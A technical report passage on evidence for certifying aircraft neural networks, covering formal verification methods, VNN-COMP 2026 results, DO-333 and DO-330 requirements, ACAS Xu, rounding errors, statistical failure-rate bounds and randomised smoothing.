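Interval arithmetic can overestimate a network's output range because it treats related values as if they could vary separately. In an extreme case, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives each term the range [0, 1] and their difference the range [−1, 1]. In a real network, each neuron feeds many others, so the overestimate grows from layer to layer, and the final range is often too wide to be useful.

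### Tighter bounds and exact answers

Linear relaxation is tighter because it keeps each neuron's limits as formulas in the inputs. If a ReLU's input is always positive, the ReLU changes nothing and the tool can leave it out. If the sign can vary, the tool encloses the bent ReLU curve between straight lines. With ε = 0.2, h₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.6, and over that range ReLU(h₂) is never above the line 0.75h₂ + 0.15. Putting this into the score gives

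> s ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.15 − 0.25 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.4

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2, where it equals 0.05, so the proof succeeds.

With ε = 0.25, even this method gives a lower limit of −0.10. Branch and bound then splits the problem into two cases by the sign of h₂. If h₂ is positive, the score is exactly 2x₂ − 0.25, which is at least 0.05. If h₂ is negative, the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.25, which is at least 0.25. Both cases are safe, so the network is robust. With ε = 0.3, the score in the first case can fall to −0.05, and the input x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.1 actually makes the network miss the runway.

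| ε | Lower limit from intervals | Lower limit from linear relaxation | True lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | −0.45 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | −0.65 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Intervals and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete. Splitting makes them complete, but each extra ReLU can double the number of cases. The general problem is NP-complete (Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*), so no known method is fast on every network. Most cases are much easier than the worst one because many neurons keep the same sign throughout a small perturbation set.

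Other complete verifiers hand the problem to a general solver. In mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), each ReLU gets an extra variable δ that can only be 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input h lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output z must satisfy

> z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ uδ, z ≤ h − l(1 − δ)

The constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly, because δ = 1 forces z = h and δ = 0 forces z = 0. The solver then searches for the lowest score.

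An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The engineer describes a failure, such as "x is in the perturbation set and s is zero or less", and a proof that no values satisfy this description is a proof of robustness. *Reluplex* (2017) adapted this approach to neural networks. Its algorithm temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

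Engineers can save time by using faster methods first. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), a presentation of work at Airbus, describes a network that predicts stresses in an aircraft's structure from 216 load values. For each of 1,000 test points, the team ran a PGD attack, then linear relaxation, then MILP on whatever was still undecided. About 45% of the points failed when the inputs could change by 5%. The attack had found all of these failures, which only the proofs could confirm.

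### What DO-333 and DO-330 would require

Aviation already accepts proofs about software. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets an applicant replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. Airbus had used proofs in place of some unit tests on the A380 before the supplement appeared in 2011.

Under DO-333, the applicant must write the property in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, which is easy to do for local robustness. The applicant must also justify that the method is sound and state and defend every assumption, such as the range of pixel values. If the analysis covers a model or source code instead of the program that runs on the aircraft, the applicant must show that the property still holds after translation into that program. Some tests on the aircraft's own computer are necessary either way.

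The supplement is harder to apply where proofs replace structural coverage, because the applicant must then show that its set of requirements is complete and that the code does nothing unintended. For the runway detector, nobody can write a formula that defines which images contain a runway. A proof could therefore replace adversarial tests within the perturbation set, but not tests of whether the detector's answers are correct.

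DO-330 covers qualification of the verifier itself. An applicant must qualify a tool if it replaces a verification activity and nobody checks the results. A neural network verifier can miss an error but can't introduce one into the aircraft, so it would usually need only TQL-5, the lowest of five qualification levels. For TQL-5, the applicant writes down what the tool must do, shows by testing that it does so, and keeps it under version control. At design assurance levels A and B, an applicant that also used the proofs to justify dropping other verification work would need TQL-4, which adds evidence about how the tool was developed.

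Testing of this kind finds faults. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eight of the 13 tools in this annual contest gave at least one answer that the organisers penalised. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave 3,164 correct answers and one penalised answer. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 penalised answers. Some penalties are for invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time but endanger nobody. A false proof is much worse, and the contest usually exposes one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

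A tool called ACT reported a proof for all 200 questions in a benchmark on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, while the next best tool reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images on which their attacks fooled the network, so there was little chance of a counterexample contradicting ACT. ACT also had ten penalised answers on other benchmarks. An applicant couldn't rely on the 200 proofs until somebody had explained why ACT reported so many more than the next best tool.

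The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. That would suit DO-330 because an applicant could qualify a small checker instead of a large, fast-changing verifier. It would also matter less who or what wrote the verifier. For example, two people used an AI coding agent to write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second with no penalised answers in the main track.

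### ACAS Xu: from days to seconds

The best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system that the MLEAP project also analysed. Its original design looks up each advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics. Researchers compressed the table into 45 neural networks with 300 hidden neurons each, which together need less than 3 megabytes. The system had already gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation can't show what a network does between the simulated cases.

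*Reluplex* defined ten properties for these networks. Some require, for example, that the system doesn't advise unnecessary turns, or doesn't advise a strong turn when the aircraft will remain vertically separated for a long time. Another limits the score that the network may give to "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is distant and much slower. Engineers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks.

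In 2017, two general-purpose SMT solvers solved none of eight simpler problems within a limit of four hours per problem, and the commercial solver Gurobi solved three. *Reluplex* solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. On the full properties, however, it took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN took only about two seconds on many of them. Some of this gain comes from graphics processors and years of tuning on the same networks, but the algorithms have also improved greatly.

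Of the 186 answers, 139 are proofs that a network satisfies the property tested and 47 are counterexamples, so the designers would still have to repair the networks or guard them, for instance with the original lookup table. Verification can also reveal unintended behaviour. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network using the verifier Marabou. It showed that the aircraft always turns away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

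These proofs cover whole regions of possible encounters, not just the neighbourhoods of test points. Cofer therefore suggests that formal methods, or very dense testing, could support small networks with a few well-defined inputs up to level A. However, the first issue of ED-324 / ARP6983 only goes up to level C.

### Bearings, cameras and larger networks

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study with Collins Aerospace, applied formal verification to a network with more inputs, which estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff would use its output on the ground. The partners concluded that formal methods can provide evidence on stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of EASA's learning assurance objectives, but that the tools need to scale better to networks with many inputs.

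Collins turned the estimator into a public benchmark of three networks with 400 to 800 inputs. In the robustness questions, between 2 and 16 of the inputs can change, by 5% to 40%. Other questions concern whether the estimate moves in the right direction when an input rises, or stays in an expected range under given conditions. In 2026, seven verifiers resolved all 62 questions, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. These results are useful, but the robustness proofs would not cover a fault that disturbed hundreds of sensor readings at once.

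Networks that process images are much harder to verify. Kouvaros and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Boeing, studied a network of about 100,000 neurons that sorts pictures taken from an approaching aircraft into vehicles, people and unfamiliar objects. They ran a verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming on 20 pictures of 255 by 255 pixels, with a two-hour limit for each.

| ε | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided after two hours |
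|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the smallest step an ordinary camera can record is about 0.004. The changes covered by the first two rows are then too small for such a camera to record, and the first row that covers recordable changes contains no proofs. A second Boeing network, which takes eight numbers describing two vehicles and decides whether to abandon a landing, was far easier to verify. The verifier resolved every query about it in under a second.

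The 2026 contest shows how much the tools have improved since then. The table gives the best result on each of five benchmarks, excluding ACT's results on the vision transformers. Where the limit varies, the table gives its average.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Time limit per question | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Collins bearing estimator | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
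| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 178 of 200 |
| VGG-16 classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are hard to bound tightly with straight lines. They also classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the questions about them cover changes of just one brightness step.

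A simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, is closer to what a runway detector needs. The best tool proved 66 of 72 properties. Each property was that the network still finds the object after any allowed change to the picture. However, the pictures measure only 52 by 52 pixels, and the designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one.

An applicant should also expect lower success rates than the winners achieve, because experts tune the competing tools and many benchmarks return every year. Teams do, however, choose their tools' settings before the final test sets appear (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 organisers included a deliberately simple tool to show what a non-specialist could achieve. It answered 1,551 of the 3,373 questions in the main track,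 about half as many as the winner.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

Engineers can make proofs easier by changing the network instead of the tool. Where adversarial training relies on an attack to find bad inputs, certified training calculates a limit on how bad any input in the perturbation set could be and trains the network to lower that limit. One popular method mixes the two:

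> loss = (1 − α) × loss on the attacked picture + α × upper limit on the loss from interval bounds

A higher α puts more emphasis on provability. Training penalises loose bounds, so the network's weights settle at values where interval arithmetic is fairly accurate.

Training networks in this way reduces their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes that RobustBench also uses. "Certified" means that the network classifies an image correctly and a verifier has proved that it continues to do so throughout the perturbation set.

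| ε | Network | Correct on unaltered pictures | Certified | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At the larger ε (about 0.03), the best adversarially trained network mentioned earlier correctly classifies about 94% of unaltered pictures and 74% of attacked ones. A certifier would have to choose between that 74%, which has held up against the attacks tried so far, and the 35% proven to hold against any attack within ε. For a runway detector, the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures would probably determine the choice.

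The choice is less stark when ε is small or the network has few inputs. The Airbus team retrained its stress predictor, using a separate network for each of the five outputs that were easiest to disturb. Ducoffe reports that certified training cut the attack's success rate by 5% to 10% compared with the team's earlier networks. The gain is modest, and the team calls the results promising rather than sufficient. Randomised smoothing, a statistical alternative, works on larger networks, but its guarantees hold only with a stated probability.

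### Proofs that cover more than small changes near a test picture

Proofs of local robustness at test images guarantee nothing about new images, but when a network has few inputs, engineers can verify its behavior over the whole input space. Clavière, of Collins Aerospace, presents a method that repeatedly divides this space into smaller regions and uses formal verification to bound the network's error. This gives a mathematical guarantee about inputs that were never in the data, whereas the usual methods give only a statistical one. The method works for networks that approximate a known function of a few bounded inputs, but it can't work on raw images because splitting each of 10,000 pixel ranges in half once produces 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ regions.

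NASA has tried to find larger regions automatically. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* describes Prophecy, a tool that infers a condition under which a network seems always to give a certain output, then tries to prove that it does. The region defined by that condition can be larger than the neighbourhood of one image and may be easier to connect to a requirement. The applicant would still have to show how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the proved regions cover.

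Another limitation is that a bound on the change to each pixel describes neither fog nor a painted sign. The reply is to describe the disturbance itself, in what researchers call a semantic perturbation set. A simple model of fog blends each pixel with light grey:

> x′ = (1 − t)x + 0.8t, with t between 0 and 0.3

With its constant b set to zero, the toy runway detector is provably robust to this fog. Its positive and negative weights cancel, so an even layer of grey adds nothing to the score. The fog only shrinks the score from 1 to 1 − t, which is never below 0.7. Yet the fog can change a pixel of brightness 0.2 by as much as 0.18. A perturbation set that let every pixel change that much independently would be 18 times the size the detector can withstand. Describing the fog directly makes the proof easier and more relevant.

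Engineers can add the fog formula to a neural network as an extra first layer, so that the combined network's only input is t. Real fog thickens with distance, so a realistic formula would also need to include the distance to each part of the scene.

When a disturbance has no simple formula, researchers train a second network to generate the images. One benchmark in the 2026 contest concerns an aircraft taxiing by camera. A generator produces the camera's view from the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and the steering network responds to that image. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine verifiers answered all 60 questions about it. The proofs hold for every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges. If it never produces a wet taxiway at dusk, the proofs do not cover that scene,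 so the applicant needs separate evidence that the generator is realistic.

A proof may cover only very small camera movements. On the MetaRoom benchmark, verifiers proved 93 of 100 properties about an indoor camera that shifts or turns slightly. A typical shift is a hundredth of a millimetre. An airliner on final approach travels that far in less than a millionth of a second.

A painted board fits existing tools better. The engineer fixes every pixel outside a patch and lets those inside take any brightness, which covers every design that could appear there. But nobody knows where the board will stand, so each possible position needs its own proof. In a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, a patch of 10 by 10 has 8,281 possible positions. At one second per proof, checking them all takes more than two hours for one picture and about three months for 1,000. An applicant could reduce this time by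 considering only positions on the ground beside the runway.

### From exact arithmetic to the aircraft's computer

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but a computer rounds them. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100 million then leaves 0, while subtracting before adding 1 leaves 1. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order in which the terms are added, and a score just above zero in exact arithmetic may come out below zero on the aircraft's computer.

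Verifiers also round their calculations. The *Reluplex* program measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded a millionth, but its designers acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 contest, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The contest's organisers now reject any counterexample that lies even slightly outside the stated inputs, and check the output by running the network in one fixed software environment. They concede that borderline cases could still give different results on another computer.

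A more direct approach is to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing neural network verifiers cannot certify the absence of faults in the code. It provides 912 test problems written in C so that general software verifiers can analyse the rounded calculations the program actually performs. The largest networks have 170,000 weights, which is large enough for ACAS Xu but far too small for most image networks.

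An applicant can also leave a margin for rounding error. At ε = 0.25, the tiny network's score never falls below 0.05. If the applicant can show that rounding changes the score by less than 0.05 for every input in the set, the proof still holds on the aircraft. Interval arithmetic can bound that change.

Larger differences can arise when engineers convert the trained network for the aircraft's computer. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a way to control them, based on work at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA. Engineers first write an exact description of the trained network, independent of the software used for training, and then build the aircraft version from it. The description can have four levels of detail:

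- the mathematical formulas alone;
- the number formats, including what happens when a result is too large for its format;
- the order of every addition and multiplication;
- the way the processor carries out each operation, which should make the results identical to the last bit.

More detail leaves less room for differences but costs more work. To decide how much is necessary, engineers compare the trained network's performance with its requirement. Suppose a network must estimate the distance to the runway within 50 metres on every test picture, and its worst error after training is 44 metres. The aircraft version may then differ from it by up to 6 metres, because

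> error on the aircraft ≤ error after training + difference between the versions ≤ 44 + 6 = 50

Valot and colleagues applied the method to several industrial networks and found that the aircraft versions could keep the required properties even with less precise numbers. The method gives applicants a practical way to address EASA's objective IMP-06, which concerns preserving properties during conversion.

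The method measures the difference between the two versions only on a set of test inputs, which is not enough for adversarial robustness because an attacker would choose other inputs. Two versions that agree on every test picture may disagree on an altered one, especially if the conversion rounds coarsely. For a robustness proof to apply to the converted network, the applicant must either bound the difference throughout the perturbation set or run the verifier again on the converted network, with the same rounding that the aircraft's computer will use.

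## Evidence from statistics: failure rates, generalisation bounds and randomised smoothing

Proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of images the applicant already has. Statistical methods also let the applicant make claims about images the aircraft has yet to meet, with a stated chance of being wrong. Whether such a claim still holds under attack depends on the source of the randomness. An attacker can influence the inputs that turn up in service, which determine a failure rate, but has no control over the noise that the aircraft's own computer adds in randomised smoothing.

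### Failure-free testing and the rule of three

Suppose the runway detector misses the runway with probability p on each approach, independently of other approaches. It then completes n approaches without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean approaches, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and p ≈ 3/n

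The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the tester sees one miss, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. The table compares it with the targets for each failure condition, assuming a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure condition | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
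|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 9 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

Retraining the network starts the count again.

In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the classic case against such testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and a test that could reliably distinguish a good system from one ten times worse would take 342 years.

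They also examined the shortcut of correcting each error as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those errors would take about 340,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. With one input an hour and a tenth of a second per test, their formula gives 32 years of testing, which 1,000 computers running in parallel could now finish in 12 days. A runway detector on a short-haul aircraft is roughly such a system, if each approach counts as one input. To meet the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ misses per approach derived earlier, 600,000 approaches without a miss would be enough, and a simulator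 that takes one second for each could run them in a week.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on two decades of debate and agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that doubts about the test equipment, and about the program that judges whether each output is right, limit what these tests can show. For a camera component, the simulated pictures may also not resemble real ones closely enough.

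### Adding evidence from before the test

A tester rarely starts from complete ignorance. The development team may have a good record, or an earlier version may have flown for years. Bayesian statistics combines such prior evidence with test results, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used it to show how little either kind of evidence contributes at the extreme. An observer with no prior view who has watched t₀ failure-free hours should give the system this chance of surviving t more:

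> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free observation. A development method's good record adds less than one might hope. If the method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the chance that it succeeds next time is, by the same reasoning, 11 in 12.

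DO-178C's committee took a similar view of reliability models, declining to give guidance on them because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, objects that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss ways of reducing risk if a standard never requires quantification. The objection seems right for moderate targets, such as those at level C, which are feasible to demonstrate.

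Later work tries to use prior evidence without overstating it. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result that any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs could give. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive a general formula for this worst case in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

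Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the runway detector misses at most one runway in a million approaches, and has no view on how high the miss rate might otherwise be. After 100,000 approaches without a miss, the formula gives at least an 88% chance that the next 100,000 will also have none. Without the prior belief, the chance would be 50%. But the belief gave 81% before any testing, so most of the 88% comes from the assessor's opinion.

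A certifier would therefore want to know where the 90% came from. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents "are so often wrong". Neural networks on aircraft also have almost no service record. One way to build a record, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping, is to put a few aircraft into service first and add more as hours of safe operation accumulate.

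The result also depends on details of the data. Salako and Muhammad warn that small departures from independence between successive inputs can change it significantly. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a study of self-driving cars, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor whose log records each failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. Even an assessor who uses such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A runway detector's log should likewise distinguish missed runways from false detections.

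### Generalisation bounds under LM-04 and LM-14

Under EASA's learning objective LM-04, the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", and under LM-14 the applicant checks those bounds against the test data. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error rate on its training data and its expected error rate in operation. A bound limits this gap, with a small chance δ that an unlucky choice of training data makes the limit wrong.

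EASA gives as an example a bound based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, which measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. With n training pictures,

> gap < √( [ d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ) ] / n )

The toy detector has 10,000 weights and a constant, so its VC dimension is 10,001. With 100,000 training pictures and δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.55. Even if the detector made no errors in training, it might be wrong on up to 55% of pictures in service, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

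For a large network, a tight bound requires an impractical number of training pictures. Suppose an image classifier has 21 million weights, as many as MLEAP's dent detector, and a VC dimension of 21 million, although the VC dimension of a deep network is generally higher than its number of weights. With 210 million training pictures, the bound is again 0.55. To reduce it to 0.01, the applicant would need about 2.6 trillion pictures.

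EASA notes that generalisation bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data. It mentions compressing the network into a simpler one, which tightens the bound, and accepts that researchers may find sharper formulas. For now, it points applicants to bounds calculated from test data.

These are much tighter because the test pictures played no part in choosing the weights, so the network's size does not matter. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent test pictures needed for the measured error rate to lie within t of the true one, except with probability δ:

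> n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For t = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, about 38,000 pictures are enough for any network. Pai applies the formula to the No Entry sign detector, which may miss at most 12.4% of pictures in service and has a target miss rate of 10% in testing. Pai sets the tolerance t to half the difference, 1.2 percentage points, which gives 26,393 independent samples.

The samples must be independent, and successive frames are not, so collecting 26,393 of them may require thousands of separate approaches or taxi runs. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint project of EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, warn that developers who evaluate several models on the same test set must control this reuse carefully, or they invalidate the guarantee. If the LM-04 bound comes from the test set, little is left to check under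 LM-14 unless the applicant keeps a second test set.

### When someone chooses the input

Failure rates and generalisation bounds both assume that inputs in service come from the same distribution as the sample. Cima and colleagues call this match essential for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. The two distributions can diverge gradually because of weather or suddenly because of an attack.

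Even 600,000 clean approaches and 38,000 correct test pictures would therefore be no evidence that the toy detector withstands an attack. Adding attacked pictures to the test set helps less than it seems to, because the resulting error rate applies only to the mix of attacks the tester chose.

A better approach is to use statistics to account for variation in scenes and formal proof to account for the attacker. For each test image, a verifier tries to prove that the network is robust throughout the perturbation set. If it succeeds for 99% of 38,000 independent images, then at least 98% of images in service are also robust to any alteration within that set, with at most a one-in-1,000 chance that the sample was misleading. Attacks can still succeed more than 2% of the time, because an attacker who learns that the vulnerable images mostly show wet runways at dusk can wait for those conditions.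 Verifiers also cannot yet handle image networks of realistic size well enough to reach 99%, which is one reason for the interest in randomised smoothing.

### Randomised smoothing

In randomised smoothing, the component takes a vote over many noisy copies of its input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the version most researchers now use:

1. Make about 100 copies of the picture, add random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and run the network on each. Note the most common label.
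2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the network gives that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit pA on the label's true probability under such noise. Accept a small chance α, such as 0.001, that the limit is too high.
4. If pA is above one half, return the label and a radius R. Otherwise, give no answer.

The radius is

> R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

where pB is an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up label, usually set to 1 − pA. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. No change to the picture with a Euclidean size below 0.58 can alter the result of the vote.

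The guarantee works because the noise blurs the difference between the original picture and the altered one. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, most of the noisy copies of the new picture could also have been copies of the old one. The label's probability therefore can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) for any network. With pA = 99% and σ = 0.25, a change of size 0.25 lowers the probability to 91% at worst. A change of size 0.58 could lower it to 50%, and the predicted label could then change.

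The toy detector provides a check. Noise with σ = 0.25 shifts its score by about 0.25, so a picture that scores +1 is four standard deviations from an error, and R is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Spread over 10,000 pixels, that is 0.01 each, exactly the limit calculated from the weights. Smoothing finds it without looking at the weights at all, which is why the method works on networks far too large for a verifier. (Estimated from 100,000 copies, the radius comes out slightly lower, at about 0.91.)

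### What the radius means for a camera

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. A Euclidean change of 0.58 spread evenly over them alters each value by 0.0015, or 0.38 of one grey level on a scale of 255. A camera cannot record a change that small. The certificate covers changes of a whole grey level only if they affect fewer than about 22,000 of the values.

With the standard deviation of 0.003 assumed earlier, ordinary sensor noise alone moves a picture by about 1.16, twice the certified radius. Two frames of the same runway, taken a moment apart, would each lie outside the other's certified region. A certificate for a test picture therefore provides little assurance about the frame the camera records in flight, and the aircraft would have to calculate a new certificate for each frame.

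More noise would increase the radius, but only up to a point. Covering a change of 0.02 in every value requires a radius of 7.8. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, reaching that radius would require a σ of about 2, twice the range from black to white, and no runway would be visible through that much noise. The radius is also too small for the painted board, because changing 100 colour pixels by half the brightness scale has a Euclidean size of 8.7.

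A variant by Levine and Feizi (2020) suits the board better. The network classifies one narrow vertical strip of the image at a time, and the component outputs the label with the most votes across all the strips. If each strip is 19 pixels wide, a board ten pixels wide touches only 28 of 224 strips, so no pattern on the board can change a label that leads by more than 56 votes. The method uses no random sampling, so its guarantee is a proof, but a network limited to strips classifies fewer images correctly.

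Smoothing also increases run time. The table assumes σ = 0.25, α = 0.001, a network that takes 10 milliseconds per copy, and the best case, in which every copy gets the same label.

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | Same change spread evenly, in grey levels | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1 second |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 10 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 100 seconds |
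| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 17 minutes |

The radius grows so slowly for the same reason as in the rule of three. After n unanimous votes, the true chance of a different label could still be about 6.9/n at 99.9% confidence, compared with 3/n at 95%. Parallel hardware can shorten the computation times, but an aircraft's computer has little spare capacity. The applicant can't avoid this computation in flight by smoothing only in the laboratory, because the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the underlying network.

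Noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using another network to remove most of the noise before classification, but this extra step increases the run time.

The chance α that a certificate is wrong is easier to accept than a failure rate, because it depends only on the random noise, and an attacker who doesn't know the noise in advance cannot raise it. Reducing α from one in 1,000 to one in a billion takes only about three times as many copies for the same radius. A certifier should still ask how the aircraft generates the noise. An applicant might prefer a fixed list of noise patterns, so that the same picture always gives the same output and tests are repeatable. But an attacker who obtained that list could design a change against those patterns,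 and the stated chance would no longer apply.

### A proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate modelled on aviation's numerical targets. An authority first specifies an acceptable failure probability and a perturbation set. The developer then estimates the failure probability with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which do not need the network's weights.

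RoMA makes random changes to one picture and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label after each change. If these scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong label would exceed a chosen threshold. gRoMA averages the results over many pictures of one category and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

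The evidence so far is encouraging for moderate probabilities. On the small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In an experiment that tested language models on text with typing errors, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, but the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee fails when the scores do not follow a bell curve. Their main example, a car's emergency braking system with a target of 10⁻⁹, illustrates the procedure but includes no measured failure rate.

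The method cannot confirm a target of one in a billion with an accuracy of 1% or 0.17 points. On a bell curve, one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the mean, but the most extreme of 1,000 samples typically lies a little over three away. Checking that the samples fit the curve therefore does not show whether the curve holds that far out. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures to reduce the margin to 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, which would take more than 70,000 years at a million pictures a second.

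Levy and Perl also say that the certificate does not cover malicious attacks, and that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The toy detector has such a weakness, and RoMA would miss it. An applicant could reasonably use RoMA's results as evidence about sensor noise under LM-12, but not in place of the adversarial test cases under LM-13.

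## Evidence from system design: monitors, backups and redundancy

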